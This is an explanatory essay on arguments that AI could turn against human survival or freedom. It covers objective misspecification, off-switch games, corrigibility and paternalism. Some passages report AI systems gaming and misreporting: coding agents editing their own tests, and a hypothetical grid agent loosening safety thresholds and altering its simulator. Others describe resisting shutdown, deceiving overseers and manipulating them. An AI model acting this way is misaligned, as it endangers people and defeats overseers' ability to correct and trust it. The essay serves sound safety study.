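# Claims that AI will turn against human health or survival, and how to assess them

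## What is being claimed?

Some computer scientists, philosophers and novelists have argued that a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system could confine people, reduce their numbers or end the species without anyone ordering the harm. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced some version of it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Recent improvements in AI have revived the worry.

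In a June 2023 interview with Global News (Mannie, 2023), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lay the groundwork for modern AI, imagined people asking an AI system to fix climate change. In his scenario, the system designs a virus that kills a large part of humanity, because the request did not spell out what counts as harm and because people are, in Bengio's words, "the main obstacle to fixing the climate crisis".

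In Bengio's scenario, the AI has no ill will toward anyone. In other versions of the worry, the AI's goal is to keep people safe, or it has concluded that people would be better off not existing. It helps to consider these versions separately, because a fact that counts against one may not count against the others.

### Four forms of the claim

The environmental claim is that an AI system pursuing an environmental result, such as less carbon dioxide in the air, would harm people because the way they live prevents that result. Bengio gives one example, and Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, reports a similar one from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, about a climate-control system that gets rid of the people who produce the emissions. In both examples, the system only has to calculate that fewer people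 means less carbon. Popular retellings often add that the machine judges humanity guilty of polluting, which neither example requires.

The protection claim is that a system pursuing people's safety, health or survival would harm them, because the surest way to secure those things is to take away their freedom. Armitage (2025), a general practitioner, gives two examples in *Artificial general intelligence*. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human ability across many fields, might sterilise people by force if it were working on maternal health, since nobody dies in childbirth without a pregnancy. An AGI working on infectious disease might quarantine everyone. The idea appeared earlier in fiction, in Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* and in Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human being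 come to harm "through inaction".

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger is the main source of the non-existence claim, that a benevolent AI system could conclude that humans would be better off not existing. His *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017) describes a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability in every field, that aims to minimize suffering and reasons that nobody can suffer from their own non-existence. Metzinger stipulates that this system fully respects human interests, so the usual explanation, that somebody gave it the wrong goal, does not apply.

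The remaining argument, from indifference, is that an AI system could destroy humanity without judging it harmful, because people are in the way of its goal. The goal can be almost anything. In the standard example, which The Week's *AI* retells, it is making paper clips. Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both argued the case at book length, and Armitage draws on them in listing "resource starvation, or collateral damage" among the ways humanity might end. The argument relies on an idea that researchers call instrumental convergence. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because doing so helps with nearly any objective. Bengio made the same point to the World Economic Forum,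 adding that the machine need not be conscious. The philosopher Karina Vold, whom Mannie also interviewed, compares people's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what a slightly cleverer species decides.

Without the judgment that humans are guilty, the environmental claim is the indifference argument with a particular goal specified. The protection and non-existence claims are different because human welfare is the goal in both. Making a system care more about people would answer the indifference argument, but it could leave the dangers described in the other two claims unchanged or make them worse.

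All four forms leave out deliberate killing by people who use AI as a weapon. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts scenarios by who intended the deaths: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. A machine that judged humanity harmful and set out to kill it would belong under AI intent. The paper-clip maker fits better under unintended deaths, at least until people try to switch it off.

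In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, backed it with the words "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists three fears: malicious people with powerful tools, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow. Much of the recent alarm is about these dangers rather than a machine's opinion of humanity. Of the four forms, only the indifference argument comes close to them.

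### Objectives, proxies and present-day models

An objective is the quantity or goal that people build, train or tell a system to pursue. The objective of car navigation software is usually the shortest travel time. An optimising system searches for the actions that score best on its objective, as a chess program does when it compares thousands of possible moves before playing one.

What people care about is often hard to measure, so designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Schools treat exam marks as a proxy for learning, and a health service might treat years lived as a proxy for a good life. A misspecified objective leaves out or distorts something its designers care about. For example, navigation software that counts only minutes will route lorries past a primary school to save one minute, because its designers left the children's safety out of the objective. Such an omission becomes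 more dangerous as a system gets better at searching for solutions, because the system finds more of the odd ones that score well on the measure without serving its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its designers or users intend, and also the work of achieving this. A spam filter is well aligned with its owner if it removes junk and lets through wanted emails, such as those from the bank. A filter that deletes every message is badly aligned, even though it stops all the spam.

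A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, and often train further to follow instructions and use tools. People use one when they ask ChatGPT to draft a letter of complaint to a landlord. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, while a plain chatbot only answers. An agent asked to book a trip will search for trains, compare fares and fill in the payment form. Most current agents are language models with extra software that gives them a memory, a web browser and control of a computer.

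In the classic scenarios, a machine has a single number to raise or lower, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide. Developers build language models differently. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal connections until it predicts text well. In post-training, they show it examples of good answers, then reward outputs that human raters prefer and mathematics or programming answers that pass a computer's check. Users, or the company running the service, tell the model what to do in ordinary words only after this training.

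Post-training rewards are numerical scores for the model's outputs on training tasks. In use, the finished model is guided by the instructions it is given and whatever tendencies it acquired in training. It does not have to keep maximising a measurement of the outside world.

This weakens the story of the over-literal machine, because the vast amount of human writing used to train a model contains plenty of evidence that people who ask for a stable climate do not want mass murder. But it also means that nobody can find the model's goal by reading its code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot anyway. Its designers had specified the right objective, but it had learned a different one. For present models, the worry about misspecified objectives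 therefore has to cover what training rewards by accident, as well as what people ask for in words.

### Five conditions

Each catastrophic scenario needs five things to be true together. In Bengio's example they are these:

1. A goal. The system pursues lower emissions in the real world, persistently enough to plan for them.
2. A harmful best means. Of all the ways to lower emissions that the system considers, killing people scores best, ahead of replacing coal plants or anything else.
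3. No restraint. No value, rule or instruction that the system follows excludes mass killing.
4. Sufficient capability. The system can design the virus, get it made and get it released.
5. A failure by people to stop it. Developers, laboratories and governments do not notice, or notice too late.

Researchers who study loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no practical way back, use coarser versions of the same list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three factors: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The goal, the harmful best means and the lack of restraint together make up the propensity. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores AI models on misaligned motive, harmful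 capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplies the three scores because the danger is high only when all three occur together. A very capable model with no bad motive therefore gets a low combined score, as does a badly motivated model that lacks harmful capability.

For the same reason, a claim is no stronger than its weakest condition. The probability that all five conditions hold is the probability of the goal, times the probability that the best means to that goal is harmful, and so on down the list. This product can't exceed its smallest factor. If four of the factors are 90% and the other is 1%, the probability of the whole scenario is about 0.66%.

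There are two ways to misuse this rule. The first is to treat the conditions as independent. A system able to engineer a virus may well also be good at hiding the work, which would make people less likely to stop it. Multiplying five separate guesses therefore tends to give too small an answer. The second is to refute one scenario and consider the subject closed. A convincing argument that killing people is a poor way to cut emissions doesn't address the scenario of the paper-clip maker.

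All four forms of the claim depend on AI being sufficiently capable, and its capabilities are changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, found that existing systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August 2026, repeats this finding but cites the report for it, so it is not independent confirmation. It also singles out Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, for continued monitoring. By September, Axios was describing dramatic gains within a year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. Anyone who dismisses the scenarios solely because AI lacks the necessary capabilities will have to keep checking whether that is still true.

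### Thought experiments, predictions and observations

Some inventors of the scenarios above did not intend them as forecasts, though people often quote them that way. Metzinger writes that the benevolent superintelligence "is not a prediction" and attaches no probability to it. His aim was to show that such a machine is conceivable, meaning that one can describe it without contradiction. A thought experiment can also expose a hidden assumption, such as that a kind machine must be safe, but it cannot make the imagined outcome more likely.

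A prediction needs to give the probability of a definite event within a stated period. Public statements about AI and extinction often leave the event or the period unclear. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some experts, and to others the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so two people who both answer 10% may be predicting different things. There is also no scientific method for calculating the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, has put the risk at 10% to 20% and has also said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The guesses of well-informed people are worth something, but they aren't based on counts of past events, as an insurer's figures for house fires are.

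Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies that had tested AI systems for eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, meaning that there are signs, but from studies with serious limitations. The phrase grades the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the studies scored high on whether its results would carry over from the test setting to ordinary use, and the review covered only systems available up to mid-2025. The reviewers don't think weak evidence refutes the theoretical arguments, because those concern abilities that the tested systems may not have had. A prediction that a later model would deceive its overseers in a power station needs its own argument, beyond the observation that a model did so in a laboratory.

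Opinion polls show what people believe. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from early summer 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. In another American poll, reported by Android Central, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity, and 60% expected it to help with problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change, which are the tasks that go wrong in the scenarios. The gap between 27% and 53% suggests that the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how. The answers also concern only the outcome, so they don't show whether people fear a machine that blames them, one that smothers them or one that ignores them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract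 from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who were much more concerned about the harm AI does now than about extinction.

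## How could a goal of repairing the climate turn a system against people?

The best-known version of the environmental claim is Stuart Russell's climate-control system. In the *New York Times* article *How to Stop Superhuman A.I. Before It Stops Us*, Russell (2019) imagined a superintelligence told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial concentration. Its solution is to reduce the human population to zero. In a BBC Radio 4 interview, which Wells reports, Russell added that even if the designers ruled out every solution that kills people, the system could persuade people to have fewer children, and no one would be left after a few generations.

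In this version, the system uses no violence. A rule against murder would not stop it from persuading people to have fewer children, which may break no law. The decline would at least be slow. If births stopped altogether, the last people would die about a century later, so governments would have decades to notice. But birth rates fall for many ordinary reasons, and there would be no particular day when something had obviously gone wrong.

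As in Bengio's scenario, the system needs no moral argument for putting nature first, only an objective that omits people.

### Variables left out of an objective

Russell had already given the general reasoning in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

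The values become extreme because nothing in the objective limits them. Software whose only objective is to minimise a building's energy bill has no reason to turn the heating down by two degrees and stop there. Each further degree saves more money, and the occupants' comfort doesn't count, so the software turns the heating off.

Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell describes a robot that pursues the wrong objective "brilliantly to the destruction of mankind". Midas did want gold, but his wish left out other things he wanted, just as the designers in the climate example left out that people should go on existing.

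*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the outcome Russell says happens "often" always happens. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, the objective includes only some of them, and resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. If the optimisation settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. One example is a recommendation system whose objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being. The total value to people rises at first, then levels off and falls, so the early results would look like a success.

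In their model, the loss is certain only if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and if at least one unmentioned attribute can fall a long way. The number of living people can fall a long way.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information about human preferences a designer would have to put into an objective to make a very capable system safe. The result applies to fixed objectives that score outcomes, such as a level of carbon dioxide, but not to objectives that score the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate people. The information required is at least roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe alternatives the designer would have to supply. The designer would need alternatives because any particular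 outcome may turn out to be unattainable, and a complex task could require millions or billions of them. Under the same conditions, a system that acted at random would be fairly harmless, because it takes skill to bring about an extreme outcome.

The proof assumes that knowing how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about how they feel about another. But human values are connected, so anyone who learns that people object to the destruction of Paris can guess how they feel about the destruction of Rome. Marklund and colleagues also consider a case in which similar outcomes form groups, and argue that the requirement stays very large, but they still assume that knowing how people feel about one group reveals nothing about the next. Language models already have a lot of information about human values from their training text, so the theorem seems to apply better to systems that start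 without it.

### A model with numbers

Suppose, in a simple model with invented numbers, that *N* billion people each cause 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, and that clean technology cuts these emissions by a fraction *a*. Total emissions are then 5*N*(1 − *a*) billion tonnes a year. With eight billion people and no cuts, the total is 40 billion tonnes, roughly the present world figure.

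A system that only minimises emissions can cut emissions per person or reduce the number of people. Unless technology can cut emissions per person to zero, total emissions are lowest when there are no people. If technology does cut them to zero, total emissions are zero at any population, so the system gains nothing by getting rid of people but still has no reason to keep them.

Now let the designers add a value w for each person. The system maximises

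wN − 5N(1 − a) = N × [w − 5(1 − a)].

Here w is the yearly emissions, in tonnes, that the designers will accept for one person to exist. Each person raises the score if w is greater than 5(1 − a) and lowers it if w is smaller, so the system keeps everyone in the first case and no one in the second.

The threshold for w is 5 without abatement and 1 when a = 0.8. If designers choose w = 2, then without abatement each person adds 2 − 5 = −3 to the score. Eight billion people therefore score −24 billion, which is worse than the 0 for an empty planet. With 80% abatement, each person adds 2 − 1 = 1, so eight billion people score 8 billion, and keeping all of them is now the best outcome under the same objective.

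The result is all or nothing because the score is linear in N, so each person changes it by the same amount. If removing one person improves the score, removing everybody improves it most. A tiny error in w can therefore decide the outcome: at 80% abatement, the best score keeps everyone if w = 1.01 and no one if w = 0.99. A curved objective is less abrupt but can still favor removing many people. For example, if damage equals emissions squared divided by 80, then with w = 2.5 and no abatement the score is highest at four billion people, about half of those now alive.

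The model leaves out the fact that getting rid of people wouldn't remove the carbon dioxide already in the air. Russell's system has to restore the gas's concentration, and part of the excess would stay in the air for more than a thousand years. To restore the concentration quickly, the system would have to capture carbon on a huge scale, and with enough capture it could deal with the emissions of living people too. Removing people would still make the job smaller, but the example assumes that it is the best means, which isn't obvious.

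### Rules, penalties and limits

The obvious fix is a hard constraint, a rule the system may not break whatever it would gain. The rule "kill no one" amounts to an infinite w for everyone already alive, but it doesn't cover people not yet born, so N can still fall to zero through a lack of births.

Designers could add a rule against influencing how many children people have. A strict version would stop the system from recommending schools for girls or better access to contraception, which tend to lower birth rates and which many people want anyway. A looser version would need a definition of improper influence. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can patch any particular failure once somebody has identified it. They worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and that some would leave no one alive to fix them.

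Designers could also penalise side effects in general, by subtracting points for differences between the actual world and the world as it would have been without the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an ideal version works if the system holds every attribute its objective leaves out constant, and the objective scores the attributes it includes the way people value them. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain. They also admit that the list of attributes to hold constant is presumably long and that nobody knows what is on it. Such a penalty is hard to apply to climate repair because the task is itself an enormous change to the world. A penalty that blocks mass death only for being a big change might also block the closure of every coal plant. To distinguish the two, the designers would have to weight changes by how much people mind them, which is the information their objective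 lacked.

Designers can also limit how hard the system optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, even an objective containing very little information about people's wishes can do some good if designers restrain the system enough. Developers of language models already do something similar when they keep a model close to its pre-trained version during later training, or stop the training early. However, a restrained system may also miss the solutions people built it to find.

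People could also revise the objective as they go. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this guarantees improvement if the designers include the right attributes each time, the system doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also remain able to make the revisions, but instrumental convergence gives a system with a fixed objective a reason to stop them.

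### Uncertainty about the objective

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that the basic mistake is giving a machine a fixed objective. He proposes instead a machine that pursues what people want, is unsure what that is, and treats their commands, choices and objections as evidence of it. The formal version is an assistance game between a person and a machine, in which the person's preferences determine the score for both players but only the person knows those preferences. The machine would then treat a request to restore the old level of carbon dioxide as one piece of evidence among many, alongside every sign that the person wants to stay alive. Russell told Conn that such a robot would have asked Midas whether he also wanted his food, drink and relatives turned to gold.

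*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes *AssistanceZero* as the first scalable method for solving assistance games. The method gave effective help in the building game Minecraft, in a setting with more than 10^400 possible goals.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to shutdown. A machine with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for a person to allow or veto it. Suppose a climate-repair AI is considering a dam that would replace several coal plants but flood a valley, and it doesn't know how much people care about the valley. It estimates a 0.7 probability that the dam is worth +10 to them and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −20.

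- Building at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, if the person knows the dam's true value and vetoes it only when it would do harm.

Waiting is better by 6, so the system has a reason to leave its off switch alone even without a rule telling it to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the system thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

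The proof assumes that the system is working for the person's benefit, that the person knows what is at stake and chooses accordingly, that asking has no downside, and that the decision comes up only once. A related proof in *Human Control* (2023) also requires the system to know whatever the person has observed. But people don't always choose well. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

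The table below keeps the stakes of the dam the same and varies how confident the system is that people want it. In the last column, the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Probability that the dam is good | Build at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

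Even with a perfect judge, the advantage of waiting shrinks from 6 to 0.2 and then to zero. With the fallible judge, the system does better by ignoring that person once its confidence passes about 95%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a similar result: when the person is imperfectly rational, a system will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

The main criticism of the approach is that a system that watches people for long enough may become almost sure what they want and then have little to learn from a veto. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute between Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which raised the objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves noted a related gap. If the system can learn about people's preferences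 in some other way, it might disable its off switch, do its research and then decide alone.

A system that has correctly learned what people want may not need an off switch, but people need one most when the system is confident and mistaken. That is also when the system has the least incentive to obey it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which errors in the system's model of human preferences remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. A climate system that is 99% sure people won't miss the valley, and is wrong, has almost nothing to gain by waiting. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the further possibility that there is no true utility function for the system to discover, because some human values may not be measurable on a common scale. The value of a valley and the value of a cooler planet might be an example.

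An AI can also fail to defer to people when nobody has made an error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants some files deleted. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. The pair score 1 point on average if the assistant always asks first. They average 1.75 if it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which might crash the computer. So even a perfectly loyal assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person. A powerful AI repairing the climate would probably know far more about the atmosphere than the officials who could veto its actions. It would lose nothing by leaving the decision to them if it could pass on everything it had observed, but they might not be able to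 take it all in.

Other researchers would rather not depend on the system's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference above the task, so that the system keeps deferring as it learns more. The paper also shows that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, so an obedient system could still carry out a terrible order. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising shutdown avoidance. This approach is closer to how developers train current language models.

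### Understanding what people meant

Many people react to the climate example by saying that such an intelligent system couldn't be so stupid. Mitchell (2019), a computer scientist, defends this view in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. She argues that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, values and social judgment, and she expects the same of any machine with general intelligence because it would develop within human society. She therefore expects common sense to temper the machine's pursuit of a goal.

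Mitchell's argument treats understanding an intention as the same thing as being motivated by it. Language models have shown that Mitchell was largely right about understanding, and it is hard to believe that a system able to outwit every government would mistakenly take a request for a stable climate literally. However, the article expected general machine intelligence to take many decades, if not centuries, and AI has advanced much faster than that suggests.

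A system can understand what people intended without being motivated to act on it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what parliament intended by a tax break for family farms and still use it for a client who doesn't farm. Understanding the intention even helps the lawyer guess which schemes the authorities will challenge. The system in Russell's example could use its knowledge of people in the same way, to predict that they will object to its plan and prepare for the objection without changing its objective.

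Mitchell would probably answer that no general intelligence could be divided like this, but admits to having no proof. Present systems provide some evidence for both sides. Developers train language models to do what users mean, and the models mostly do, so their understanding clearly affects their actions. But Marklund and colleagues cite reports of coding agents that altered the tests of their own work to get better scores. It would be odd to explain that as a failure to understand what a test is for. Experiments are needed to settle whether training reliably ties a system's choices to what it understands, and how present models weigh nature against people.

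### What AI controls in energy and climate work

No publicly known AI system has the job in Russell's example, or any means of carrying it out. Most AI used in this field in 2025 and 2026 makes forecasts, helps with planning or runs particular pieces of equipment. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put into regular service an AI model that only produces forecasts. In April 2025 PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, announced that it would use Google's AI tools to speed up its handling of requests to connect new power plants.

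AI directly controls some equipment, within narrow limits. Google reported in 2018 that it had let AI adjust the cooling in several data centres, with a local control system checking each action and operators able to take over at any time. Other software decides when to charge a battery or shifts a thermostat by a degree or two. Their objectives are things such as energy use, cost and temperature, and they control pumps, fans and switches. The European Union's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply as high-risk and calls for human oversight of such systems.

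Software maintenance is a more realistic way for an AI system to do serious damage in this field. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software running a power grid, with the objective of minimizing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, and the agent can make them with only permission to edit the code, without being put in charge of the grid.

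## How could a goal of keeping people healthy and alive lead to confinement?

The protection claim concerns a system whose objective is to keep people safe, unlike the climate scenarios, in which the designers leave people out of the objective. The danger lies in how the system keeps them safe. The classic version is Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, in which robots called humanoids follow the directive "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) describes how the humanoids won't let the main character's wife cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, or drive in the country, because human drivers sometimes crash. They take away novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. When people find this unbearable, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the urge to rebel and the memory of having rebelled.

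The humanoids' takeover is mostly peaceful. Owners sign over their property in return for lifelong service. The main character refuses, goes bankrupt, and loses the business to a bank that the humanoids now run. So people fail to stop the humanoids partly because the offer is attractive.

### A duty with no stopping point

Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to injure a human being. A robot that does nothing fully obeys that half of the law, but it constantly breaks the half that forbids allowing harm through inaction, because someone is always doing something risky, such as climbing a ladder.

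A duty to prevent all harm can never be completed, because some danger always remains. Once the knives are gone from a house, the biggest danger is the stairs, and after the stairs it is the bath. Asimov's Second Law tells robots to obey people unless doing so conflicts with the First Law. If even a tiny risk counts as harm, a robot will nearly always have to disobey an order to leave someone alone.

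Human duties of care are limited by principles other than harm. English law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, and a doctor's duty to treat ends when a competent patient refuses. Neither Asimov's laws nor Williamson's directive contains such a limit.

Asimov drew a happier conclusion from almost the same rules. In his story *The Evitable Conflict*, computers called Machines manage the world economy and quietly arrange small losses for executives who oppose them, because they reason that humanity is better off with the Machines in charge. Stoddard attributes the difference to politics, since Asimov saw economic planning as a benefit and Williamson saw it as a threat to individual freedom. In both stories, though, the machines end up deciding how much say people have.

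In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls this general pattern "perverse instantiation", in which a system satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates what its programmers intended. Told to make people smile, an imaginary system paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to touch the face, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Told to make people happy, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. Armitage's example of an AGI that ends deaths in childbirth by sterilising people follows the same pattern. As with the climate system, having accurate information about what people wanted wouldn't be enough to stop the AGI.

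### Counting years

A simple model shows how little it takes for confinement to be the better option under a goal of keeping people alive. Suppose a person runs the same risk of death, *h*, every year. The chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Summing these chances over *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives a life expectancy of 1/*h* years, if the year of death counts as a full year.

Suppose people who are free have a 1% chance of dying each year, so they live 100 years on average. If confinement cuts that risk to 0.9%, they live about 111 years. A system designed only to maximize years of life would therefore confine everyone, because each person would gain about 11 years.

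If the designers count a confined year as worth a fraction *q* of a free year, confinement scores *q*/0.009 and freedom scores 1/0.01. Confinement therefore scores higher only if *q* is greater than 0.9. In general, the threshold for *q* is the risk in confinement divided by the risk in freedom.

This has an awkward consequence. Suppose that accidents cause 0.1 percentage points of the yearly risk and illness causes the rest, and that confinement prevents every accident but no illness. As medicine improves, the threshold falls:

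| Yearly risk from illness | Life expectancy in freedom | Life expectancy in confinement | Confinement wins if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 100 years | 111 years | 0.90 |
| 0.4% | 200 years | 250 years | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 500 years | 1,000 years | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 909 years | 10,000 years | 0.09 |

Unlike in the climate model, where better technology removed the reason to get rid of people, better medicine here strengthens the case for locking them up, because accidents make up more of the danger that remains. The threshold would stay the same only if the outside world became safer at the same rate.

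One objection is that a crude prison would probably shorten lives, because isolation and inactivity are bad for health. This objection is weaker if the prison is comfortable and provides company, exercise and good food, as a capable system presumably could.

### Who decides what a confined year is worth?

Health economists already use a weight like *q*. In a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, a year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year with a serious illness falls in between. One way to find the weights is to ask people how many years of life they would give up for better health. Someone who values ten years with an illness the same as eight in full health gives the illness a weight of 0.8. Similarly, someone who would swap 100 confined years for 90 free ones, but no fewer, has a *q* of 0.9.

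A system that took its *q* from existing health data could easily set it too high. The EQ-5D, a questionnaire that many health services use to describe a patient's condition, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, but has no question about freedom. A fit, cheerful person locked in a pleasant house would lose points mainly on usual activities.

The answer also depends on whom the system asks, and when. People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect, because they have adapted, and people might adapt to confinement too. If the system measures *q* by how content its captives are, it can raise *q* by changing the captives, as the humanoids do with surgery. If it uses an average, it can also overlook people who would find confinement much worse than others do. Suppose most people rate life in confinement at 0.95, a keen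 mountaineer rates it at 0.3, and the average is 0.92. A system that relies on the average would confine the mountaineer with everyone else.

Economists mostly avoid these problems because they use QALYs to compare treatments competing for a limited budget. Patients can still refuse a treatment, even one expected to add ten QALYs, and a surgeon isn't entitled to operate on them if they do. The confinement example goes wrong when the system uses the number of QALYs in place of the patient's consent.

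### Is autonomy part of a good life?

Philosophers disagree about why confinement would be bad for someone who lives longer and feels fine. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. They value autonomy, or control over one's own life, only insofar as it makes people happier, which it tends to do because people usually know their own tastes and resent interference. If the humanoids' surgery really left people happy, a hedonist would have trouble saying what those people had lost.

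On other accounts, running your own life is part of what makes it good. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites Aristotle, who understood well-being as flourishing through virtuous action, and Martha Nussbaum, who ties it to achieving one's full human potential. By that standard, the happy prisoner is missing part of a good life, even without noticing. Surveys can't easily settle the disagreement, because both sides expect free people to be happier on the whole.

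Even if autonomy counts as part of welfare, a system can trade it for other gains in welfare. Suppose losing freedom lowers the value of each year by 0.4, leaving *q* at 0.6. That penalty prevents confinement in the first two rows of the table but not in the last two. To rule out confinement in every case, the designers would have to treat autonomy as a constraint, a right that the system must respect even when ignoring it would leave the person better off. Medical ethics treats autonomy roughly this way, since a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion even if they will die without it.

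*The Veto Variable* describes a subtler problem. A system that correctly values human welfare has no reason to kill people, but it may still gain by making sure they never overrule it. It could manipulate the few people who can switch it off or change its goal, and the harm to them would barely affect the total welfare of humanity. On the paper's assumptions, with 1,000 overseers in a population of eight billion, the system benefits from manipulating them if doing so secures more than about one eight-millionth of the goal. Humanity would keep its formal authority but never get to use it, much as in *The Evitable Conflict*.

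The argument applies only to a system that treats its goal as settled and expects nothing useful from human correction, unlike the machine in the off-switch game, which is uncertain about its goal. The paper acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such systems are.

### When is paternalism justified?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, without their agreement. Few philosophers reject it entirely. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time for a warning. A passer-by may grab the person, who presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. But once the person knows the bridge is dangerous, Mill thinks the choice is theirs. Philosophers call this view soft paternalism, because it allows overriding only choices that people make in ignorance or when they can't think properly.

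Hard paternalism overrides informed choices as well, and needs a stronger defence. Seat-belt laws are a familiar example, where the burden is small and the possible harm is death. Anything more intrusive usually requires that the person can't decide at the time, as with a small child or a delirious patient, that the harm would be grave, and that the interference is as mild and brief as possible. The humanoids fail these conditions because they override competent adults' choices over trivial risks and never stop.

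Quarantine has a different justification, because it protects other people. That could justify Armitage's AGI confining someone with a dangerous infection, but confining healthy people would require another argument.

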